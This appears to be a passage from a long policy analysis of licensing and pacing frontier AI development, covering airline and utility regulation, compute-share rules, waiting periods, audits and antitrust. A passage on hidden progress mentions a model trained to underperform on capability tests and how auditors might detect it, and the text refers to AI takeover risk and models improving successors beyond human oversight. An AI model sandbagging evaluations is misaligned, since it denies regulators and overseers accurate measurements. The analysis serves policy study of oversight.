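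Having more developers would make the threat of closure more believable. A government that closes one company out of eight loses little, while closing one out of two leaves it dependent on a single supplier. But in Gan's main scenario, two developers race more slowly than three, so a government choosing the number of licences would face a trade-off between a more believable threat and a slower race.

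The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the closest real test. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems. The company said it would support lawful national security uses except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

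The government acted here as a customer, and Anthropic had no licence to lose. The company stayed in business and remained a leading developer. But the episode shows that an American administration will cut off an important AI supplier, at least when it can turn to others. The government may depend on having some frontier developer rather than any particular one.

The dispute also shows that a developer can lose official favour without breaking a safety rule. Anthropic and its customer disagreed over who decides how the armed forces may use a model, and Anthropic was penalised for insisting on more restrictions than the customer wanted. A private company arguably should not be able to veto lawful military uses, but that is a separate question from whether it develops AI at a safe pace.

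If developers expect this to happen again, a licence will be worth less to them. If there is a yearly chance h that the government withdraws a licence for political reasons, whatever its holder does, the licence is worth roughly R/(ρ + h). With h at 10 per cent, the $20 billion licence is worth about $10 billion, and every threat to withdraw it is half as strong.

The licence deters breaches less if officials dislike the restraint itself, because a developer that complies may also lose its licence. If the chance of losing it is 50 per cent after a breach and 20 per cent after compliance, only the difference of 30 percentage points discourages the breach. The $20 billion licence would then deter breaches worth up to $6 billion, compared with $10 billion if compliance carried no risk of losing it.

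A developer might protect itself by becoming hard to replace, which would probably mean having the most capable models. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had fallen out with Anthropic, was using the company's strongest model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, part of the military still found the model worth using a few months after the ban. Developers could conclude that a lead in capability protects them better than a government's promise, which would give them another reason to race.

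Courts could help protect a licence from political disputes. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval. According to the Straits Times, the bill would also require an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Requiring similar approval to withdraw a licence would lower h. It could also lower p, because the government would have to convince a judge, and secret research leaves little evidence.

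Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the company survived. If protected profits are $2 billion a year and inspectors find 80 per cent of breaches, a one-year suspension after every discovery would cost an offender an expected $1.6 billion. Permanent closure carried out one time in ten would have the same expected cost. A developer that feared being overtaken would also be deterred by the prospect of losing a year to its rivals.

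## What firms compete on when prices and entry are fixed

When licensing fixes prices and keeps out new firms, the licensed firms still want one another's customers. Since they can't win them with lower prices, they will look for something else to offer, and in AI the obvious choice is a more capable model. If they spend the profits that their licences protect on this competition, the threat of losing a licence becomes weaker.

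### How airlines spent their protected profits

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, which routes they served and what they charged. Airlines chose how often to fly, and the 1938 law barred the Board from using an airline's operating certificate to restrict its schedules or equipment. A passenger offered the same fare by two airlines would usually take the more convenient flight, so each airline had a reason to add departures. Airlines also competed on meals and comfort, and in the early 1970s American Airlines put piano bars in some of its jumbo jets.

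Suppose three airlines serve a route that 900,000 people a year fly at a fixed fare of $100, so the airlines share $90 million. Each flight has 150 seats and costs $5,000, and each airline's share of the passengers equals its share of the flights. The airlines start with 8,000 flights a year between them, which leaves their planes three-quarters full. An extra flight brings its airline about $7,500 in fares, all taken from the other two, so all three keep adding flights. They stop at a total of 12,000, when an extra flight would bring in only the $5,000 it costs.

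With n airlines and total fares of M, spending on flights settles at M(n − 1)/n.

| Airlines on the route | Share of fares spent on flights | Flights a year | Seats filled | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 9,000 | 67% | $45m |
| Three | 67% | 12,000 | 50% | $30m |
| Four | 75% | 13,500 | 44% | $22.5m |

Many airline managers believed that the airline with the most flights won a larger share of passengers than its share of flights. Such an advantage makes the rivalry more expensive. If an airline with twice as many flights as a rival attracted 2.3 times as many passengers, three competing airlines would spend 80 per cent of their fare revenue on flights.

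The real industry behaved much like this. By the early 1970s the large airlines were filling only about half of their seats. George Douglas and James Miller, in *Economic Regulation of Domestic Air Transport* (1974), found emptier planes on routes with more competitors and on long routes, where the Board's fares were furthest above cost. High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable, because they spent much of the money flying empty seats.

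Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were largely outside the Board's control and charged much less. In the mid-1970s, the flight of about 340 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost around $19, while the 400-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost around $42. William Jordan, in *Airline Regulation in America* (1970), compared California's airlines with the federally regulated ones and estimated that fares would have been roughly a third to a half lower without the Board.

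Calling the intrastate airlines "unregulated" is a little misleading. The 1978 D.C. Circuit ruling *The People of the State of California and the Public Utilities Commission* arose from a conflict between federal and state agencies that both regulated fares in the two states. California's commission could approve fares throughout, but it did not control entry until 1965. The intrastate airlines also put more seats in each plane and offered no first class, so their lower fares partly reflected plainer service.

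In 1977 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the federally regulated airlines could have charged less and still earned about the same return on investment as the rest of American business. To do so, they would have had to fill more seats, use each plane more and choose more efficient aircraft. GAO found the case for more competition persuasive but thought its study left open what would happen if regulation ended completely.

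The airlines knew they were flying too many empty seats. In 1971 the Board let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on some of their busiest long-distance routes, and their planes filled up. No airline had been willing to cut flights alone, because its rivals would have taken the passengers. The agreement worked because the airlines were competing on the number of flights, which the Board's control of fares and routes had never restricted.

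The same arithmetic can apply to an AI franchise. Suppose three licence holders charge regulated prices and together have $90 billion a year left after paying to serve their customers. If each developer's share of customers equals its share of spending on better models, the three will spend a total of $60 billion a year on capability research. Two developers would spend $45 billion. Both totals are higher if customers strongly prefer the best model, as seems likely for difficult work.

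Lower regulated prices would reduce research spending. If the regulator allowed the three developers to earn only $30 billion above the cost of serving customers, their research spending in this example would fall to $20 billion. But lower prices would leave less profit that the government could threaten to take away, and investors could still pay for research in the hope of a much larger prize later.

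Airlines' extra flights were wasteful, but airlines could cancel them the next season. Capability research accumulates, so a few years of this kind of competition would leave every developer with more powerful models, even if they all later regretted the expense.

### Why a utility may build too much

Electricity and water companies usually face a different kind of price control, called rate-of-return regulation. The regulator lets a company charge customers enough to cover its running costs, such as wages and fuel, and to earn a set percentage on the capital it has invested in power stations, pipes and other equipment. This is meant to give customers fair prices and investors a fair return.

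Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that this arrangement can reward a monopolist for investing too much. Suppose the company has capital K, which costs it a fraction c a year to finance, and the regulator allows a return of s. If the company earns everything it is allowed, its profit after financing costs is

(s − c)K

When s is above c, each additional dollar of capital adds s − c to yearly profit. Cutting running costs adds nothing, because the regulator passes the savings on to customers. The company therefore behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, and uses more of it than it needs.

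Consider a licensed AI monopoly with an allowed return of 10 per cent and a cost of capital of 7 per cent. It can serve its customers from a $10 billion data centre if it pays engineers $1.5 billion a year to make its software efficient. Or it can build a $20 billion data centre, put up with less efficient software and pay engineers $1 billion. (The example leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out chips, which the regulator would let the company recover.)

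| | $10bn data centre | $20bn data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, per year | $1.5bn | $1.0bn |
| Financing at 7% | $0.7bn | $1.4bn |
| **True yearly cost** | **$2.2bn** | **$2.4bn** |
| Revenue allowed by the regulator | $2.5bn | $3.0bn |
| Profit after financing | $0.3bn | $0.6bn |

The larger data centre does the same job as the smaller one but costs $200 million more a year. An unregulated company with the same customers would choose the smaller one, but the regulated company doubles its profit by choosing the larger, and its customers pay $500 million more.

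When regulation leads an electricity company to build too much equipment, the excess is mostly wasted. Rumbos shows in *Endogenous Capital Utilization and the Averch-Johnson Effect* that a regulated monopolist with too much equipment also uses it less intensively, so regulation affects the amount of capital in use less than the amount built. An AI developer, however, can use idle chips to train its next model. A form of regulation meant to protect customers could therefore make them pay for computing power that speeds up capability research.

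The developer's profit also depends on how the regulator accounts for training. If the regulator treats a $5 billion training run as an operating cost, the developer only recovers what it spent. If the regulator instead treats the finished model as capital, the run adds $150 million a year to profit for as long as its full cost stays on the books.

A regulator could refuse to allow a return on computing power that does not serve customers. If the company used half of the $20 billion data centre only for training, it would earn $1 billion a year on the other half and pay $1.4 billion a year to finance the whole, a shortfall of $400 million. That would remove the reward for overbuilding, though a developer that expected a big enough prize might accept the loss. The rule would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can answer customers' questions during the day and train a model at night.

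The Averch-Johnson effect depends on several conditions. If the allowed return equals the cost of capital, the company gains nothing by adding capital, but it also has no reason to keep its costs down. A ceiling on returns that is too high to restrict the company has no effect. The company must also be able to raise its prices to collect the extra revenue, which is easier for a monopolist than for one of three rivals.

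The evidence from electricity is also disputed. In 1974, Léon Courville and Robert Spann each published a study that found signs of excess capital in American power companies. Paul Joskow objected the same year that regulators don't constantly adjust prices to hold a company's return at a fixed level. They pay more attention to prices, and tend to leave a company alone as long as its prices don't rise. The company then keeps whatever it saves, so it has less reason to overbuild.

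Joskow's objection may apply well to AI, where the price of a given capability has usually fallen quickly. A regulator that saw prices falling every year might not look closely at the developers' returns. The developers could then keep the profits from greater efficiency and spend them on research, so the race could continue even with no reward for overbuilding.

### Research inside a secure monopoly

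The Bell System, made up of AT&T and its subsidiaries, seems to offer a more encouraging precedent. It ran most of the American telephone network under public regulation for much of the twentieth century. Telephone customers helped pay for Bell Laboratories, whose researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and did fundamental work on lasers, computing and information theory. With few rivals in telephone service, Bell could wait for long-term research to produce results.

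Bell was slower to turn some of its research into products. Its engineers outlined a cellular telephone network in 1947, but American customers could not buy cellular service until 1983. Part of the delay came from the technology, which needed decades of development, and from federal regulators, who took a long time to release enough radio spectrum. But Bell also had no competitor in the telephone business that could force it to hurry.

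That kind of delay would slow an AI race only if it affected research as well as sales. A secure AI monopoly that behaved like Bell might release new models slowly while its researchers built and used much stronger ones internally. In Gan's model, training and using a powerful AI system are both dangerous whether or not the public can buy it, so the most serious risks could still grow while the company looked cautious to customers.

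In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit that accused it of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree, let Bell keep its telephone monopoly but largely confined it to that business. Bell also had to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures the decree's effect on later inventions by comparing how often they built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents from other companies. Free licensing increased the number of inventions building on Bell's patents by 17 per cent, mainly because young and small companies used them. The version published in 2020 reports that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications.

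A likely reason for the difference is that Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary. Another company could use Bell's inventions for free and still have nobody to sell telephone equipment to. If that is the reason, a closed market can discourage outsiders from inventing even when they have the necessary knowledge. That supports the idea that a franchise could slow AI developers outside it, provided they had no other customers.

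Sharing research can remove the reward for speed in Gan's model, but requiring an AI franchise to publish its methods could help unlicensed or foreign developers catch up. The Bell decree similarly spread knowledge to companies outside the protected industry, and many of them used it to make new things.

The study covers inventions that built on Bell's patents, so it doesn't measure how fast Bell would have worked with more competitors. Bell's own research also benefited from unusual talent and a great deal of money. The case shows that a company can do important research without a close rival, so a lack of competition alone would not necessarily stop an AI monopoly from advancing capabilities.

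### Treating AI as a public utility

Proposals to regulate AI as a utility have become common. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares the large models that other companies build products on with electricity infrastructure. Altman has predicted that people will one day buy intelligence much as they buy electricity or water. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, considers which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which legal tools suit each layer. The layers include chips, cloud computing (renting computing power in data centres), models and the applications built on them.

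According to Sitaraman, public utilities tend to provide services that many other activities depend on, in markets where competition works poorly. This may be because one or a few companies can serve everyone more cheaply, or because customers find it too hard to switch. Past examples include railways, banks and grain elevators. Legislators never applied the same rules to all of them, so calling AI a utility does not determine which rules should apply to it.

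Utility regulation doesn't necessarily slow development. Sitaraman's list of the traditional aims of utility law includes preventing destructive competition, which could describe a capability race. But the list also includes building infrastructure on a large scale, and Sitaraman notes that some of the aims are to speed an industry's development. A government that wanted electricity in every town had good reason to reward construction, but it would have much less reason to reward building AI systems as fast as possible when nobody yet knew how to control them.

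Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) discuss the tools in more detail in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They want to stop a few technology companies from using control of one layer to dominate the next, and expect this to encourage innovation. Their article does not discuss capability races, so the last column below is an inference.

| Tool | How it could apply to AI | Likely effect on a capability race |
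|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Cloud companies may not also sell models or applications | Independent developers get fairer access to computing power, so there may be more close rivals |
| Equal access | Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers must serve similar customers on the same terms | A leading developer gains less power over other businesses, but rivals can catch up more easily |
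| Price regulation | A regulator sets what a company may charge | Depends on the profit allowed, and on whether computing power earns a return |
| Interoperability | Customers can switch between clouds or models without rewriting their software | Customers move to the best model sooner, so a lead is worth more |
| Public option | The government offers cloud computing alongside private companies | More researchers and developers can afford to train models |

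The conflict is clearest with an interoperability rule, which would benefit customers but increase the reward for being ahead. In Gan's model, developers slow down when finishing early does less to improve their chances of winning customers. If customers can switch AI models easily, a developer with a slightly better one will win more of them, and faster.

Equal access could instead reduce the incentive to race. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes how Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. The report it summarises recommends a law that would stop model developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. The developer of the best model could then not hurt a rival's products by denying them access to it. Being first would be worth somewhat less, although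 the developer would still earn money by selling the model to everyone.

Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, doubts that the comparison with utilities works at all. Lockwood wrote *A critique of the call for public AI* in response to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), which called for publicly owned AI as well as utility-style regulation of private companies. Lockwood most harshly criticizes the paper's assumption that the government could hire enough AI experts just by paying more, but also argues that utilities are tied to the places they serve, while AI companies face competitors all over the world. A business may be able to use a foreign AI model instead of a domestic one. Lockwood asks what would stop AI development from moving to countries with looser rules.

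A government could partly answer this objection by regulating data centres, which are hard to move once built, and by controlling what its own citizens and companies may buy. But it could not set a foreign developer's prices or limit its research. Protected prices might even help that developer by giving customers more reason to look for a cheaper alternative. The objection is strongest against a closed national franchise that relies on high profits.

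Lockwood also rejects the idea that the industry lacks competition, citing how many people in it work more than 60 hours a week. Those hours suggest that a small number of developers can compete very hard. They don't show that competition works well in every layer of the industry, because rivals in one layer may all depend on the same supplier in another. Regulation designed to increase competition is a poor fit for a capability race, where fierce competition is the problem.

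### Leaving capability unregulated

The airline case suggests that regulated developers would compete on capability if the rules allowed it. The Board's airlines could not cut fares or choose their routes freely, so they competed by adding flights. Licence holders that couldn't undercut each other or enter each other's markets would have a similar reason to offer better models. Customers care about capability at least as much as airline passengers cared about departure times, and better models also help developers build the next ones.

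This shift needs only two or more developers with customers to win and enough money that they are free to spend on research. It can happen even when the firms are honest and the regulator is strong. Bell lacked close rivals in its main business, so the comparison with airlines doesn't apply to it. A regulator could remove the reason to compete for customers by assigning each developer a fixed group, as electricity companies often have their own areas. That would reduce the commercial reward for a better model, but developers that wanted to be first for other reasons would still race.

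Regulators would also have to define capability broadly. If they limited only the number of chips used to train a model, developers could spend more on better data, more efficient training methods or, as OpenAI did with o1, extra computation after training. Each new restriction would give developers a reason to look for something else the rules didn't cover. An airline regulator could count flights from a public timetable, whereas much of the work that makes an AI model more capable happens on the developer's own computers.

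## Licence conditions that limit the speed of development

If licensed developers compete on whatever the rules don't restrict, a government could limit the speed of development as a condition of the licence. The limit would be the same for every licence holder, including newcomers. Developers could still lose customers to rivals, but one that fell behind could not catch up by exceeding the limit.

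In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a speed limit common to all developers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent without changing the prize, the number of developers or their incomes. But each developer has a strong reason to cheat. At the common pace, Gan's formulas imply that each of the first months a developer secretly saved would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, mainly through better odds of winning the prize. The extra danger would lower that payoff by less than 0.1 per cent for each month saved. A speed limit therefore needs to be tied to something auditors can measure and developers can't easily disguise.

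### Four limits that auditors could check

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for slowing American developers. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. The AI Futures Project intended the options as federal rules rather than licence conditions, but a regulator could write any of them into a licence.

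The simplest licence condition is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Auditors would check where the computing power went. A company could not train a new frontier model, but it might stockpile training data for later, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The rule would also leave no computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, this would halve the rate of safety learning, because the other half needs no dedicated computing power. The AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

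A second option would require companies to use minimum shares of their computing power for purposes other than making models more capable. For example, a company might have to use 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that the customers were real. To stop companies getting round the rule, the group would ban them from buying back training data that outside firms had generated with their models, and from training on customers' conversations.

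Checking the safety share is harder, because much research improves both safety and capability. The group proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code, so that a company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But a company afraid of leaking its best methods might keep them out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5 per cent, letting auditors approve some secrecy, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

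Gan's model gives a rough idea of what these shares could achieve. If every developer puts 5 per cent of its computing power into capability research and the usual 5 per cent into safety, the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Extrapolating from Gan's formulas suggests that raising the safety share to 25 per cent lowers the probability to about 12 per cent and lengthens the race from 18 months to 33. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too. If it improves them as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would, the probability is about 19 per cent. Both estimates depend heavily on how fast safety research produces useful knowledge, which nobody has measured.

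Fixed shares also slow development most in its early stages, when models are less dangerous. The third option, a limit on which models companies may use for AI research, has the opposite pattern. Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The faster AI progresses, the further a nine-month-old model lags behind the newest one, so the rule has the most effect when progress is fastest. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development would expect the rule to be a small burden. Companies would also usually release a model to the public before using it to build its successors.

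Auditors would have to know when each model finished training and examine how the company was using it internally. If the rule exempted testing and safety work, a developer could describe capability research as one of these. The group would like such exemptions but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the probability that each company's work would lead to an irreversible takeover by AI, and the government would limit the weighted average of their estimates. Unlike the other options, this would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if that method made models less efficient. In the group's example, each company would be allowed to create a risk of about 1 per cent a month, whereas American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion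 flight hours.

A monthly ceiling on risk does not limit the total risk. If three companies each used their full allowance for 18 months, the combined probability of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. If slower development extended the period to 30 months, the probability would rise to about 60 per cent. The regulator would have to tighten the ceiling as development slowed, or set a limit for the whole period.

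This ceiling is also the hardest of the four to enforce fairly. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. A required share of computing power is the same for every company, and an official who ignored a breach could less easily call it a matter of judgement. In August the AI Futures Project's best guess at an ideal system was the risk ceiling, but by December the group favoured limits on the computing power used for AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

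### The proposals of 30 November 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators in each company, coordination between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. On 30 November, he outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

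The speed limit is similar to the nine-month rule, but the wait is much shorter. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend that period. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next with no human involved or able to understand what is happening.

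Lifland supports the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and reach a similar result for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait applies to each new model. It doesn't grow much further because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

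These estimates are uncertain, and they come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. But they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in his first essay, hoped pacing would provide. Gan's results suggest how much a delay of this size might help. Halving every developer's research share, which also delays the finish by about four months, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 per cent. A waiting period might lower it somewhat more, because it slows the later and more dangerous stages most.

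A developer could weaken the rule by improving a model in steps too small for any new version to count as significantly more capable. In his estimate, Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, with safety work exempt. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. This criticism of the voluntary rule is fair, and it would also apply to a legal rule unless an outsider made the decision.

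On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and society could raise that limit as safety methods and human capabilities improved. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

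OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that does not depend on a particular exam. But a model can improve by reasoning through a problem in steps without getting better at predicting text, so developers could avoid the limit by concentrating on reasoning.

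OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this weakness and says perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own results, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

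Thresholds restrict how far developers may go without proving that their models are safe. Developers could still race between thresholds, and the first to produce convincing evidence of safety could go ahead before the others. This might encourage safety research, but it would also reward a developer for persuading the regulator quickly.

### What weaker measures achieve in Gan's model

Gan compares the common rule with less demanding measures. Developers in the table put 5 per cent of their computing power into safety unless a different share is listed.

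| Measure | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer puts 25% into safety, but speed is free | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer adopts the common rule's pace, and two do not | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

Requiring more safety research makes conditions safer, but this encourages developers to hurry, which offsets part of the benefit. They raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, all the computing power the safety requirement leaves them. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 per cent (again an extrapolation). Combined with a common rule on speed, the same safety share lowers the probability to 4.1 per cent.

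The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, also doesn't limit the speed of development. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still not limit developers' speed. Better audits could reduce danger in other ways, but the model does not measure how well audits work.

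If a single developer slows down to the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the improvement from applying the rule to everyone. Most of this reduction comes from the lower risk at the developer that slows down. If its rivals did not react, the probability would still fall to about 61 per cent.

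Under Gan's formula, that developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 per cent. If it cut its research share only as far as 5 per cent, it would still have a chance of about 15 per cent, but the probability of catastrophe would be 65 per cent. A company could therefore reasonably believe that every developer should slow down and still refuse to be the first to do so.

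The 6 per cent result requires a delay of more than four years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so the delay under a national rule might have to be closer to the 12-month version.

### When companies slowed down on their own in 2026

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Axios had reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release the next month. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it does not know whether other developers follow comparable standards.

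OpenAI's rivals continued to release models after it paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Frontier models take months to prepare, and the companies may have planned these releases long before the pause, so the timing does not show that either company sped up because of it. OpenAI's pause did not lead to an industry-wide one, which is consistent with Gan's finding that one developer's restraint has a limited effect.

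Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

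Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because launching a product six weeks late might lose Anthropic customers, but research continues during the delay and the company can use what it learns when training begins. A licence condition that only postponed training runs would therefore slow capabilities much less than one that limited research.

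Tech Trenches is more sceptical about the dates. Outsiders never saw the original training schedule and won't see the new training run begin, so they can't confirm how long the delay lasted. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay credible, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but Anthropic is still the only source for both dates.

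### Hidden progress

Two developers can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator if each threatens to speed up when the other does, but a slower pace is harder to sustain this way if a company can make progress in secret. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research gradually raises the level of capability they can handle. The firms share the risk of a disaster, and they can go on racing indefinitely if that risk is low but not if it is high.

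A likely reason is that a rival can't respond to progress it hasn't noticed. Suppose three developers agree to a common pace, and one secretly gets six months ahead. In Gan's model, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to about 44 per cent if the others find out too late to respond. Even an honest developer might speed up as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement.

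Product releases are poor evidence of compliance, since a company can keep its strongest models internal. It could also train a model to perform badly on tests of AI research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on those tasks to bring out its real ability, and by using other AI systems to search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

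Embedded evaluators could look for both problems. The safety non-profit METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and practices, and the next month it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An outside group can therefore learn something about the pace of progress inside a company that cooperates. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

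AI auditors might ease this conflict. A company could let an AI system examine confidential records and report any breach before its memory is wiped. Whistle-blower protections could also help, because hiding a large training run would require many employees to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks these protections might be enough to enforce compute shares if the penalties were harsh.

Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. To avoid this, auditors could tell the regulator whether a developer had complied without revealing to rivals how capable its models were.

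### Whether developers may agree to slow down

American antitrust law treats the same pause in development very differently depending on who decides it. Under the "per se" rule, courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering whether the competitors had good reasons. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

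*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by Nicholas Felstead, applies these rules to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which has four versions. Under the proposal, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and other developers would pause similar work until someone had investigated.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
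|---|---|
| Each developer alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers, by a contract with one another | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
| A common auditor, through separate contracts with each developer | Uncertain, though independent tests could support a rule-of-reason argument |
| The government, through a law or regulation | None for complying with the requirement |

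Separate contracts don't remove the antitrust problem, because each developer still promises to stop when another's model fails a test, so one company's failure restricts another's output. Developers could argue that the auditor is setting a safety standard, since courts judge qualifying work on technical standards under the rule of reason. Gan notes that this distinction might justify allowing standards for the pace of research while prohibiting agreements on prices or output, but the model doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

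The signatories of the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and lawyers cited by Gan warn that these meetings may cause antitrust problems. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

A speed limit in a licence would not need such an exemption if the law required developers to follow it. That requirement would protect developers when they complied with the published limit, but not if they privately agreed to go even slower.

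## How government approval of models worked in the United States in 2026

The United States came closest to licensing frontier AI in the summer of 2026. For about four weeks, the federal government used an export restriction and an informal request to largely decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No American law limited the speed of AI development that year.

### From a voluntary programme to an export licence

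On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

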